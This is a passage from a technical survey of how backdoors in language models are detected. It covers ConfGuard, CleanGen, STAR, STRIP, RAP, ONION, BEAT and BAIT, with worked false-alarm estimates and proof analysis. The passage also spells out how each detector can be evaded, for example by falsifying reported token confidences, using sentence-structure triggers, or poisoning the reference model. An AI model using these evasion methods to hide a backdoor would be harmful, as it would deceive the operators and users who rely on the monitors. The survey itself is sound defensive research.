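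| Detector | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 88.87% / 53.04% | 54.31% / 15.01% | 89.82% / 63.43% | 1.35× |
| ONION | 3.93% / 9.87% | 19.50% / 3.20% | 5.08% / 6.36% | 2.02× |
| CleanGen | 94.46% / 16.34% | 70.99% / 2.38% | 80.33% / 54.35% | 2.42× |
| ConfGuard | 99.43% / 1.65% | 99.30% / 5.27% | 97.00% / 7.77% | 1.004× |

ConfGuard clearly did best overall, but the alternatives were at a disadvantage. ONION looks for odd words in a prompt, and four of the five triggers were sentence structures or styles with no odd word to remove. The perplexity test looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, which is almost the reverse of what ConfGuard looks for.

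CleanGen is designed to repair answers by replacing suspicious tokens as the model writes. To use it as a detector, Wang and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the original and repaired answers were, and raised an alarm when the similarity fell below 0.4. This added step may have caused some of its errors. CleanGen also needs a trusted model that splits text into the same tokens as the monitored model, and in this test it used about 7 gigabytes of additional GPU memory.

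The table shows each detector at a single threshold, so it doesn't show the full trade-off between false alarms and missed backdoors. On UltraChat, CleanGen raised fewer than half as many false alarms as ConfGuard but missed 29% of the backdoored answers. Comparing AUROCs, or true positive rates at the same false positive rate, would be fairer.

### Short answers and long ones

False alarms were low partly because the multiple-choice answers followed a short template, "The answer is". When the chosen option is a letter or a single word, the whole answer is only five or six tokens long, so it can't contain the run of ten high-confidence tokens that triggers ConfGuard, however confident the model is. The false alarms that did occur must have come from longer options, or from models that kept writing after they had answered. The low rates on these datasets are therefore weak evidence that ConfGuard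 would rarely raise false alarms on ordinary prose.

UltraChat contains ordinary prose, but the 50-token limit restricts answers to two or three sentences. Many chatbot answers are several hundred tokens long, and a reasoning model can write thousands. ConfGuard raises an alarm if a long run occurs anywhere in the answer, so longer answers have more chances to trigger a false alarm.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose each clean token has a probability p of being near-certain, independently of the others. For a required run of k tokens in an answer of n tokens, the expected number of sufficiently long runs is

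pᵏ × [1 + (n − k)(1 − p)]

If half of the tokens are near-certain, k is 11 and n is 50, this equals 20.5/2,048, or about 0.01. The chance of a false alarm is therefore about 1%. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the expected number is 0.24 and the chance of at least one alarm is a little over 21%. The result is sensitive to both p and k:

| Near-certain share of clean tokens | Required run | False alarms at 50 tokens | False alarms at 1,000 tokens |
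|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 1.0% | 21.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 2.0% | 38.5% |
| 60% | 11 | 5.9% | 76.9% |
| 50% | 16 | 0.03% | 0.75% |

The two published versions of the algorithm differ by one token, and that difference nearly doubles the false alarms. The increase is larger if more tokens are near-certain, which is likely after reinforcement learning has lowered a model's entropy. Requiring 16 near-certain tokens in a row solves the problem in this model, but ConfGuard would then miss the website target, because that sentence has only about a dozen tokens.

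Real tokens are not independent, and near-certain ones tend to cluster in lists, code and copied passages, so the table is only a guide to how false alarms grow with length. If every stretch of 50 tokens independently carried the 5.27% risk measured on UltraChat, an answer of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm roughly 66% of the time. That estimate is probably too high, because false alarms are likely to be concentrated in certain kinds of request, so several would often fall in the same answer. Wang and colleagues didn't test longer answers, so the actual figure is unknown.

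### Rare triggers and false alarms

Half of the test prompts contained the trigger. In a real service almost none would, and this changes how much an alarm is worth. Suppose a provider handles a million prompts, of which one in 10,000 is triggered. ConfGuard performs as it did with Llama on UltraChat:

- Of the 100 triggered prompts, it catches about 99.
- Of the 999,900 clean prompts, it flags 5.27%, or about 52,700.

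Only 99 of roughly 52,800 alarms, or about 0.2%, are correct. Using the much lower false positive rate on SIQA, 1.65%, raises the share to only 0.6%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

The experiments were too small to show whether ConfGuard can reach such a rate. UltraChat's test set has 500 prompts. Even if ConfGuard had raised no false alarms on 500 clean answers, its true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%.

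A single user who sends 50 prompts a day would see two or three false alarms daily and, at the same trigger rate, one triggered answer every 200 days. They would probably stop paying attention to the alarms before a triggered answer appeared.

Despite this calculation, ConfGuard could still be useful as a first filter. Stopping the answer at every alarm would interrupt about one clean conversation in twenty. It is more realistic to pass flagged answers to a slower, more accurate check, which would have to examine only about 5% of the traffic. A provider could also group the flagged passages by wording. The 99 correct alarms would all contain the same text, whereas many of the false ones would differ from each other. Common licences and disclaimers would also form groups, but a person could dismiss those quickly. Wang and colleagues didn't test a second stage like this.

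### Which providers still report token probabilities

Wang and colleagues propose two uses for ConfGuard. A provider can run it on a model it has downloaded or trained on outside data, since it can read the token probabilities directly. A customer can run it on answers from an API to check whether the provider has deployed a backdoored model, but only if the API returns token probabilities. Providers usually report these as natural logarithms, called logprobs, and ConfGuard's threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a logprob of about −0.01.

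Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide that OpenAI has since archived, as evidence that commercial services offer logprobs. OpenAI's newest models provide less access to them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the logprobs settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run with reasoning turned off, so they don't offer logprobs at all. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, and *Using GPT-6* implies that they still return logprobs with reasoning off.

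Even where the setting exists, it hasn't always worked. One user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, tested four models with reasoning turned off. All four returned the single most likely token and its probability, which is enough for ConfGuard, but three gave a server error when the user requested two or more alternatives. Detectors that compare several possible tokens would have failed on those three models.

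Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, and Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the feature no longer worked, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a reply confirmed that Gemini 3 models intentionally don't return logprobs. Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both logprobs settings as ignored. A customer who requests logprobs gets an ordinary answer without them and no error message.

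Companies that host open-weight models give customers more access to logprobs. DeepInfra returns the logprob of each generated token in every request mode, with up to 20 alternatives per position. DeepSeek's API probably offers logprobs too, since a third-party library documented on pkg.go.dev has a setting to request them. Customers of these services can run ConfGuard, as can anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, but customers of the most capable proprietary models mostly can't.

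### Whether a customer can trust the numbers

When the customer suspects the provider, a more basic problem is that the probabilities come from the same server as the answer. Wang and colleagues label this server "Malicious Server" in their diagram of the scenario.

A dishonest provider could evade ConfGuard by falsifying a small share of the confidence values. One value at or below 0.99 resets the counter to zero, so if the provider reported 0.985 for every tenth token, ConfGuard would never raise an alarm. The provider wouldn't have to change the other values or the text of the answer.

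The customer could try to check the reported value by sampling the same token repeatedly. Suppose the true probability is 0.999 and the provider reports 0.90. If 100 samples all give the same token, the customer has good reason to be suspicious, because that would happen only about 3 times in 100,000 if 0.90 were correct. But if the provider reports 0.985, 100 identical samples are unremarkable, because they would occur 22% of the time if that value were correct. The customer would need about 300 identical samples to bring that chance down to 1%, and would have to repeat the test for each suspicious token. The provider also does the sampling, so it could falsify the samples too.

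An honest provider may also alter the numbers. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user claims that OpenAI computed the logprobs it reported separately from the ones it used to choose tokens, and hid the values for special tokens and for tokens outside the 20 most likely. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this in the thread. If true, it would have little effect on ConfGuard, which needs only the most likely token, but it would affect methods that need the full distribution.

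ConfGuard is therefore much better suited to a provider that distrusts a model it has downloaded than to a customer who distrusts the provider. It could still help a customer whose provider is honest but has unknowingly deployed a poisoned model, because the reported probabilities would be genuine.

### Later tests and related detectors

Independent evidence on ConfGuard is scarce. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) applied a modified version to backdoors that stay dormant until a developer merges the model with others, and found that this version detected the backdoors only once they were active. This is expected, since a dormant backdoor produces no anomalous answer for a runtime detector to examine. The test doesn't replicate the original results, because the modification replaced fixed target responses with unsafe behaviour in general.

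Token probabilities have worked less well as a signal in agents. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) used an analysis adapted from CleanGen to compare the average probabilities of planted and other tokens while agents carried out tasks in several steps. The planted tokens were slightly more probable on average, but the difference was inconsistent across tasks, even when the backdoor controlled the agent. *BackdoorAgent* attributes this to the structure of the tasks, in which the harmful step may come late and be mixed with ordinary reasoning, retrieved memories and tool output. An average can hide a short locked run, so a counter might still catch an agent that writes out a fixed command. It would have fewer tokens to count if the backdoor only changed which file the agent opened.

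ConfGuard does not let operators choose in advance how many attacks it will miss. In *SAFER*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues propose a runtime defence that lets operators control the false acceptance rate, the share of poisoned prompts that get through. They argue that this control matters most where even a rare failure could be catastrophic.

*STAR* (2026) is a detector for reasoning models that uses a different measure of confidence. For each token of a finished answer, it divides the probability the model gives the token with the prompt by the probability without it, keeping the earlier part of the answer the same. If a token has a probability of 0.90 with the prompt and 0.03 without it, the ratio is 30, which suggests that something in the prompt pushed the model towards that token. *STAR* then takes the logarithm of each ratio so that it can add up the evidence over many tokens.

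This could avoid some of ConfGuard's false alarms. Once a model has begun to recite a well-known licence, it gives the next word a very high probability with or without the prompt, so the ratio stays close to 1. The same reasoning suggests a limitation, because the later tokens of a memorised target also follow almost automatically from the earlier ones. The ratio should therefore be highest in the first few tokens, where the trigger has the most influence. *STAR* runs its check only after the model has finished answering, so it doesn't slow down the answer but can't interrupt it either.

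## Comparing probabilities across models and altered prompts

ConfGuard applies one confidence threshold to every kind of text, although a clean model is more certain when it writes a software licence than when it writes a poem. Other detectors avoid a fixed standard by comparing the suspect model's probabilities with those of a second model, or by comparing its output before and after a change to the prompt. These comparisons can reveal an open-ended backdoor, which may never produce a run of near-certain tokens. They require more computation, and the defender usually needs something trustworthy to compare with.

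### CleanGen and the probability ratio

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, run a second language model, the reference model, alongside the suspect one. For each token that the suspect model writes, CleanGen calculates a suspicion score:

s = probability under the suspect model / probability under the reference model

Both models see the same prompt and the same answer so far. In the main experiments, CleanGen works through the answer as follows:

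1. The suspect model writes four tokens.
2. The reference model reads all four in a single pass and gives its own probability for each.
3. CleanGen keeps the tokens up to the first one with a score of 20 or more.
4. It discards that token and any after it, inserts the reference model's choice instead, and returns to step 1.

One of the test models had a backdoor that advertises McDonald's. In reply to a question about polygons, it gave a normal definition and then said that polygons occur in everyday objects, such as the logo of McDonald's. These invented probabilities show how CleanGen would treat part of that sentence:

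| Token | Suspect model | Reference model | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| such | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.7 | keep |
| as | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 | keep |
| the | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.7 | keep |
| logo | 0.40 | 0.01 | 40 | replace |

The suspect model gives "logo" a probability well below 100%, so ConfGuard would ignore it. CleanGen replaces it because the reference model gives it a much lower probability. It keeps "as" because both models give it the same probability. Since no probability can exceed 100%, a score of 20 is possible only when the reference model gives the token 5% or less. A well-known licence therefore causes no false alarm if the reference model has also memorised it.

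Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on five backdoored models with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the attack success rate with and without it:

| Planted behaviour | Without CleanGen | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Negative statements about Joe Biden | 35% | 2% |
| A line that prints "pwned!" in Python code | 45% | 0% |
| Mentions of McDonald's | 20% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in the second turn of a chat | 65% | 2% |
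| Harmful advice in a single answer | 77% | 3% |

Only the "pwned!" line has entirely fixed wording. The negative statements and the harmful advice vary from answer to answer, and CleanGen suppressed them almost as well. The results changed little when Li and colleagues set the threshold anywhere from 5 to 50. CleanGen also had little effect on general quality, lowering scores by at most 0.04 points on MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10.

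CleanGen is better at repairing answers than at reporting attacks. On clean prompts, it replaced fewer than 5% of tokens. It usually replaced more on triggered prompts, but it replaced fewer with the "pwned!" backdoor because the planted line was a small part of the code. An operator who counted replacements would have missed that attack, even though CleanGen had removed the line.

### Where a trusted reference model could come from

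The reference model must split text into the same tokens as the suspect model. If "McDonald" is one token for the suspect model but two for the reference model, the reference model gives no single probability to divide by.

The suspect model's base model, the version before fine-tuning, is a natural candidate for the reference model because it normally has the same tokenizer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 1,800 conversations from UltraChat and 200 examples of harmless behaviour. The defence worked about equally well with 1,000 to 3,000 conversations, and with any of four Llama base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. A small amount of training is enough because the reference model can be weaker than the suspect one.

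A base model is a safe reference only if the attacker poisoned the fine-tuning stage. Hu, Hu and colleagues planted their download command in pretraining, so a reference model built on the same base could also contain it. If the suspect model gives a token of the command a probability of 0.96 and the reference model gives it 0.94, the score is 1.02 and CleanGen keeps the token. Two models from different developers can also share a backdoor if both developers fine-tuned on the same poisoned public dataset.

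Wang and colleagues object that CleanGen requires a completely clean model with the same vocabulary, which is hard to find. Li and colleagues, however, accept a reference model with a backdoor, as long as a different attacker planted it. When they used three of their backdoored models as references for one another, the attack success rate was between 0 and 5%. They left out the case in which the same attacker had poisoned both models, and acknowledge that CleanGen might fail there.

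However, those success rates cover only the suspect model's backdoor, and a poisoned reference model could introduce another. If a prompt contains the reference model's trigger, that model gives its planted text a probability near 1 and every ordinary token a tiny one. If the suspect model then writes an ordinary word with a probability of 0.50 and the reference model gives that word 0.001, the score is 500, and CleanGen would replace the harmless word with the planted one.

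Legitimate differences in training cause a milder problem. A model fine-tuned on medical records might give the name of a drug a probability of 0.60 where a general reference model gives it 0.01. CleanGen would flag the name as suspicious and replace it with a word from the reference model, which has less medical training. Li and colleagues tested general-purpose assistants, so their results don't show how often this would happen with a specialist model. The same problem may partly explain CleanGen's frequent false alarms on CommonsenseQA in Wang and colleagues' comparison, if their reference model was trained like CleanGen's original one, without examples in the multiple-choice format.

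Tuning the reference model on the same kind of data would reduce these false alarms, but that data may be private or poisoned. Researchers still compare fine-tuned models with their base models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies this method, called model diffing, to backdoor detection.

### Using the same model without the prompt

*STAR* needs no second model, because its ratio compares the suspect model's probabilities with and without the prompt. It targets attacks that don't change the model's weights. The attacker hides a trigger and misleading instructions in the prompt, for example through a third-party service that passes users' questions to a commercial model. CleanGen doesn't suit these attacks, because it compares a poisoned model with a clean one, and here the model is already clean.

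A single high ratio means little, because any relevant answer depends on its prompt. *STAR* therefore keeps a running total, known in statistics as a CUSUM:

new total = max(0, old total + log ratio − allowance)

If the allowance is 1, a token that is 30 times more probable with the prompt than without it has a log ratio of 3.4 and raises the total by 2.4. A token that is equally probable either way lowers the total by 1, though never below zero. A long stretch of tokens that depend strongly on the prompt therefore pushes the total over the alarm threshold, while the increases from scattered ones are offset by the tokens between them.

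In tests with three attacks and five reasoning datasets, *STAR* had an AUROC of at least 0.989 on both Llama3 8B and Qwen3 8B. It needed only one additional pass over the finished answer.

These results may not carry over to backdoors in the weights. *STAR* ignores the first tokens of an answer, where the probabilities without the prompt are unstable. In a memorised target response, those tokens should have the highest ratios, so *STAR* would skip the strongest evidence. A short target could also end before the count begins.

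### STRIP and RAP

Before chatbots, researchers first altered inputs to detect backdoors in classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A backdoored classifier gives the attacker's label to any input with the trigger.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, noticed that making a trigger this strong also makes it detectable. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits to read any image with a small square in the corner as a 7. When they blended a clean image of an 8 with images of other digits, the predictions varied, but when the 8 had the square, the classifier predicted 7 for every blend. STRIP makes many such blends of each input, adds up the entropy of the predictions and flags the input if the total is low. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall.

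The same calculation works for text with two labels. If the classifier gives the labels probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 on each of ten altered copies, the total entropy is 9.7 bits. If the trigger keeps the probabilities at 0.99 and 0.01, the total is 0.8 bits. In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) altered texts by replacing some of the words. Their method missed 1.1% of triggered texts on average at a false positive rate of 3%.

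Replacing words can also remove the trigger, so the altered copy behaves like a clean one. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested STRIP on texts with a single trigger word or sentence. At a false positive rate of about 1%, STRIP missed between 1% and 88% of triggered texts, depending on the dataset and the attack.

Yang and colleagues' own method, RAP, adds a rare word, such as "cf", and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The defender adjusts only the numbers that represent this word inside the model (its embedding), to make the added word lower the probability of one chosen label by at least a set amount, such as 0.1, on clean texts. The probability falls less on a triggered text, because the model has learned to give the attacker's label whatever else the text contains. RAP therefore flags a text when the fall is too small. For example, the probability of "positive" might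 fall from 0.95 to 0.80 for a clean film review but only from 0.99 to 0.98 for a triggered one.

On three sets of reviews, RAP missed at most 1.35% of triggered texts at a false positive rate of about 1%. On two sets of online comments, it missed at most 0.18% in five of six tests and 9.67% in the sixth. The defender has to choose which label to protect, or repeat the procedure for each one.

Neither method transfers easily to a model that writes whole answers. A chatbot has no short list of labels, and its answers to altered prompts differ in wording even when their meaning is the same. Wang and colleagues also note that altered prompts add delay, since each may require another answer. STRIP's principle could still apply to a backdoor with a fixed target response, because every altered prompt that keeps the trigger would produce the same text, whereas an open-ended backdoor would produce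 different text each time.

*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested two later methods that compare the meaning of whole answers. Deletion removes one word at a time from the prompt, and Paraphrase translates the prompt into German and back. Both methods raise an alarm if the answer changes greatly. Against backdoors that remove refusals, their average true positive rates ranged from 20% to 76% at a false positive rate of 5%, depending on the attacks and the dataset. One reason is that a small change to a harmful prompt can greatly change the answer even when the prompt contains no trigger. If Deletion removes the word that makes a request dangerous, a clean model may answer instead of refusing.

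### ONION and triggers that are not words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for the trigger in the prompt and don't examine the suspect model's probabilities at all. They use GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of the whole text, p₀, and then its perplexity without word i, pᵢ. The word's suspicion score is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

An out-of-place word makes the text harder to predict, so removing it lowers the perplexity and gives the word a high score. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold before passing the text to the suspect model. In one film review, an attacker inserted "mn" into the phrase "frowns on mn more than a few faces". ONION deleted "mn" and also the harmless word "screen" from earlier in the sentence. The backdoor stayed inactive, and the loss of "screen" made almost no difference.

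Across several attacks on two kinds of classifier, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about 1 point. This reduction in attack success depended on ONION finding the trigger. In a test with film reviews, every attack succeeded when ONION left the trigger word in place, compared with 18% when it removed the word.

A trigger that is a natural sentence is harder to find because none of its words looks out of place. In Yang and colleagues' tests on reviews, ONION missed between 3% and 8% of texts with a rare trigger word but more than 99% of those with a trigger sentence. ONION also did worse on offensive comments, where ordinary texts already contain rare words.

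Structure and style triggers defeat ONION more thoroughly because there is no inserted text to remove. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes two well-known attacks that use them. HiddenKiller paraphrases sentences into an uncommon structure, such as a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. StyleBkd uses a language model to rewrite the text in the style of the Bible or poetry while keeping its meaning.

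The sentence "When the film ended, the audience left" fits the HiddenKiller structure. Its perplexity might be 60. Without "film", the sentence is ungrammatical and its perplexity might rise to 200, so the word's score would be −140. ONION deletes only words with a positive score above its threshold, so "film" stays. Even if ONION deleted an adjective or two from a longer sentence, the clause structure would remain and could still activate the backdoor. A style trigger could also survive such deletions, because style depends on the choice and order of many words. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) concludes that a change in perplexity no longer reveals such triggers.

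ONION has carried over to generative models better than STRIP and RAP because it uses only the prompt, not the model's response to it. Researchers still use it as a baseline, scoring each prompt by its largest change in perplexity. Its results vary widely. In Yi and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was between 93% and 97% for a trigger phrase of three invented words, but for the single word "SUDO" it was 67% on one dataset and 43% on another.

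### BEAT and the harmful probe

Yi and colleagues designed BEAT to detect backdoors that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The triggered answer is different for every harmful request, so there is no single target response to detect. The refusals that the trigger suppresses are much more alike, so BEAT looks for the loss of a refusal, whatever answer replaces it.

In BEAT, the defender chooses a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, and joins each incoming prompt to it. The model still refuses if the prompt is clean, but it is much more likely to comply with the probe if the prompt contains the trigger, because the backdoor turns off refusals.

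Yi and colleagues first confirmed this with the model's own probabilities. Their probe was a request for a program to hack a government database. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the training loss, to measure how much the probabilities for the first token of the answer changed. Ordinary prompts and harmful prompts without the trigger barely changed them, while harmful prompts with the trigger generally shifted them substantially.

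Many services don't report probabilities, so BEAT estimates the shift from samples:

1. Before deployment, generate ten answers to the probe alone and keep the first ten words of each.
2. For each incoming prompt, generate ten answers to the probe and prompt together and keep the first ten words.
3. Convert each of the 20 openings into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets of ten, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

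BEAT compares the two sets of answers using the earth mover's distance, the smallest total change in meaning needed to turn one set into the other. Suppose all ten answers to the probe alone are refusals, but after BEAT adds a triggered prompt, seven answers comply and three refuse. If the distance is 0 between two refusals and 0.8 between a refusal and an answer that complies, the score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a clean prompt causes only one answer in ten to comply, the score is 0.08.

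Short samples are enough because a model usually refuses in its first few words. Longer samples made detection slightly worse because they added irrelevant differences in the reasons given for refusing. To choose the probe, Yi and colleagues generated repeated answers to each of ten harmful requests and picked the request with the most consistent answers.

BEAT was tested on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with a word, a phrase and a long literary passage as triggers. It was also tested on five Llama-2 models that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning. The average AUROC was 99.6%, and BEAT detected every triggered prompt at a false positive rate of 5%. It did equally well on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with the word trigger. These are strong results for open-ended backdoors, although each test used only 100 triggered prompts.

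Joining two prompts changes the overall sentence structure, which could hide a structural trigger. BEAT's AUROC for such a trigger was 93.7%, compared with 75.8% for ONION. Yi and colleagues raised BEAT's AUROC to 96.5% by averaging the scores from three probes.

The defender has to set the threshold without seeing a triggered prompt. Yi and colleagues set it at the score that 95% of clean validation prompts fell below. On new clean prompts, this gave false positive rates of 5 to 8%, about as high as ConfGuard's on UltraChat. An alarm doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, because BEAT also reacts to jailbreaks, prompts that persuade a clean model to drop its refusals. Its AUROC was between 91% and 99% for the three types tested. Blocking jailbreaks may be useful, but the defender would need another test to tell whether someone had tampered with the model.

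### When refusals reveal nothing

BEAT works only if the backdoor affects refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on six models with a different kind of backdoor, in which three trigger words make the model assign the wrong label to a review or news article. At a false positive rate of 5%, BEAT detected 0% to 2% of triggered prompts. Its AUROC ranged from 34% to 92.6%.

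On the model with the AUROC of 92.6%, BEAT caught only 1% of triggered prompts at the 5% false positive limit. Both figures can be correct if a few clean prompts scored higher than nearly all the triggered ones. Together, they imply that BEAT would have caught at least three-quarters of the triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 15%. The signal was therefore present in this model, but too many clean prompts also produced it. For three of the other models, the AUROC was close to or below the 50% expected from guessing.

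The same reasoning suggests how BEAT would handle two kinds of backdoor that Yi and colleagues did not test. BEAT should detect a trigger that replaces every answer with a download command, because the command would also replace the model's refusal of the probe. It would probably miss a backdoor that makes the model disparage one politician, because the model would still refuse the probe.

The model must also refuse harmful requests in the first place. In another experiment in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle*, a version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused at most 2% of 99 harmful prompts before it was backdoored. The defender might not find a usable probe for a model like this, because the trigger has almost no refusals to remove.

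### What each method costs and requires

| Method | Additional work | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| CleanGen | A reference-model pass for every four tokens, plus rewriting after each replacement | A reference model with the same tokenizer and without the same backdoor; the suspect model's token probabilities |
| *STAR* | One more pass over the finished answer | Token probabilities for the same answer with and without the prompt |
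| STRIP | One prediction for each altered copy | Label probabilities; clean examples to set the threshold |
| RAP | One more prediction | The model's weights; clean examples; a label to protect |
| ONION | One GPT-2 calculation for each word, plus one for the whole prompt | Clean examples to set the threshold |
| BEAT | Ten samples of ten words | A probe that the model refuses; clean prompts to set the threshold |

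The number of model calls only roughly predicts the delay. ONION runs GPT-2 201 times for a 200-word prompt, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. BEAT's ten samples share the same prompt, so a server can generate them together. This took 0.67 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 2.78 seconds when generating them one at a time. BEAT therefore adds little time to an answer of several hundred words but multiplies the time for a one-word answer.

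CleanGen's delay depends on how many tokens it checks at once. With one at a time, answers took 1.85 times as long as normal on average, because the reference model had to run for every token. With 20 at a time, they took 1.93 times as long, because CleanGen discarded more text after each suspicious token. Checking four at a time was fastest, at 1.30 times as long as normal, although CleanGen was slower in Wang and colleagues' tests.

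For customers of a commercial service, access is a bigger obstacle than speed. CleanGen has to replace a token and have the suspect model continue from the edited answer, which many chat services don't allow. STAR needs probabilities for an existing answer under a different prompt, which a service can't provide if it reports logprobs only for the text it is generating. BEAT needs only ordinary text output, so it can work even where the provider has withdrawn logprobs. But it attaches a harmful request to every prompt it checks, so a provider that monitors for abuse could mistake the customer for an attacker and suspend the account.

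## Scanning a model by searching for its hidden response

A model scanner has to find a backdoor while the model is still answering normally. It could search for the target response, but not by trying every possible text, because there are far too many. The planted slogan "Micheal! He is the best" is seven tokens long for Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, candidates of that length.

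*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reduced the search to 32,000 starting points by trying every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer and checking whether a fixed text follows. This works because a model that trains on the same target many times learns the order of the target's tokens, as well as the link between the trigger and the target. Given the first token, the model therefore tends to write the rest, even when the prompt contains no trigger.

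Suppose the target is "Click [malicious address] for more information". The scanner puts "Click" at the start of the answer to several ordinary prompts. A clean model continues with "to explore the natural wonders" after a question about national parks, and with "for a fun and simple meal idea" after one about cooking. The backdoored model continues with the malicious address every time.

Unlike ConfGuard, BAIT averages the next-token probabilities over all the prompts. A clean model might give "to" a probability of 0.9 after one prompt, "for" 0.9 after another and "the" 0.9 after a third. Each prediction is confident, but each word averages only about 0.3 across the three prompts. Text that is predictable only because of its prompt, such as a copied passage, therefore gets a low score.

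### The theorem and its assumptions

Shen and colleagues derived a lower bound on how strongly a backdoored model continues its target. The bound, their Theorem 4.4, uses these quantities:

- α is the average probability of the whole target response when the prompt contains the trigger.
- β is the average probability of the correct answers to clean training prompts.
- ε is the poisoning rate.
- m is the number of tokens in a response, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.
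- Q(t) is the average probability of the target's token number t, over arbitrary prompts, when the earlier target tokens are already in the answer.

For every t from 2 to m, the theorem gives

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m))/(|V|−1)]

where ≳ means "at least approximately".

The theorem assumes that the trigger and the target occur only in the poisoned examples. It also assumes that every token in a response has about the same average probability, so a ten-token target with α = 0.8 has a probability of 0.8^(1/10), or 0.978, per token. Shen and colleagues checked the second assumption on four models. In the Llama 2 model, every token of the target had a probability close to 1, as assumed. In its clean answers, the average probability ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 depending on the token's position, compared with an assumed value of 0.81.

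For one poisoned Llama 3 model, α was 0.8, β was 0.15, ε was 0.01 and m was 10. At the second token, the numerator is 0.01 × 0.8^0.4, or 0.00915. The first term of the denominator is 0.01 × 0.8^0.1, or 0.00978. The second term is only about 0.0000013, because the vocabulary has roughly 128,000 tokens. The bound falls slowly as the response continues:

| Token number t | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
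| Lower bound on Q(t) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Without the tiny second term, the bound simplifies to α^((t+1)/m), and the poisoning rate cancels out. A low poisoning rate therefore matters mainly because it may leave the target poorly memorised, which lowers α.

All five values are above one half, so no other token can be more probable on average than the correct one. A scanner given the right first token could therefore rebuild the target by always choosing the most probable next token. But BAIT raises an alarm only when the average probability exceeds 0.9, and the bounds for this model average 0.86 over tokens 2 to 10, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that BAIT would flag the model. For a ten-token target, that guarantee would require α to be at least about 0.86.

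### Where the proof can fail

The proof treats the presence of the trigger as a hidden fact and uses Bayes' rule to infer it from the start of the answer. Let p₁ be the probability of the opening target tokens with the trigger, and p₀ their probability without it. Then

chance that the trigger is present = ε·p₁ / [ε·p₁ + (1−ε)·p₀]

Before the answer begins, this chance is ε, or 1% in the example. The first target token, with a p₁ of 0.98 and a p₀ of about 0.0000013, raises it to 99.99%. A model that followed this rule would then continue as if the trigger were in the prompt.

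The rest of the proof drops the case without the trigger, which can only lower the total, and then bounds an average. One published step wrongly treats a ratio as at most 1, although it can be close to 100 when ε is 0.01. The result still holds. The ratio has the form A/B, where A is a probability and therefore at most 1, so A/B is at least A²/B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of A²/B is at least (average of A)²/(average of B), which leads to the same bound.

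A more serious weakness is the tiny value of p₀, which Shen and colleagues obtained by assuming that clean answers spread their leftover probability evenly over the vocabulary. But real answers often begin with the same few words. If "We" opens 2% of clean answers and the other values stay the same, the chance that the trigger is present rises only to 33%, and the bound for the second token falls from 0.94 to 0.31.

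The problem usually lasts only a token or two, because ordinary answers soon diverge from the target. If "We have" opens 0.02% of clean answers, the chance returns to 98% after the second token. But a scanner that picks the wrong second token never reaches that point.

The bound also depends on treating the trigger as hidden, although the model can read the whole prompt and so has the information to tell that the trigger is absent. A model that used this information perfectly could continue "We have" in an ordinary way, and the bound would not apply. Real backdoored models probably complete the target because its opening never appears in their training data without the trigger, so they don't learn to continue it differently. An attacker could add examples of the opening without the trigger, and Shen and colleagues tested this.

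The case for BAIT therefore depends more on measurements than on the proof. When α was close to 1, the measured values of Q(t) matched the bound well. In the model with an α of 0.8, they diverged from it at later tokens. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that measured values can fall below the bound because the first assumption may not hold in practice.

### The search procedure

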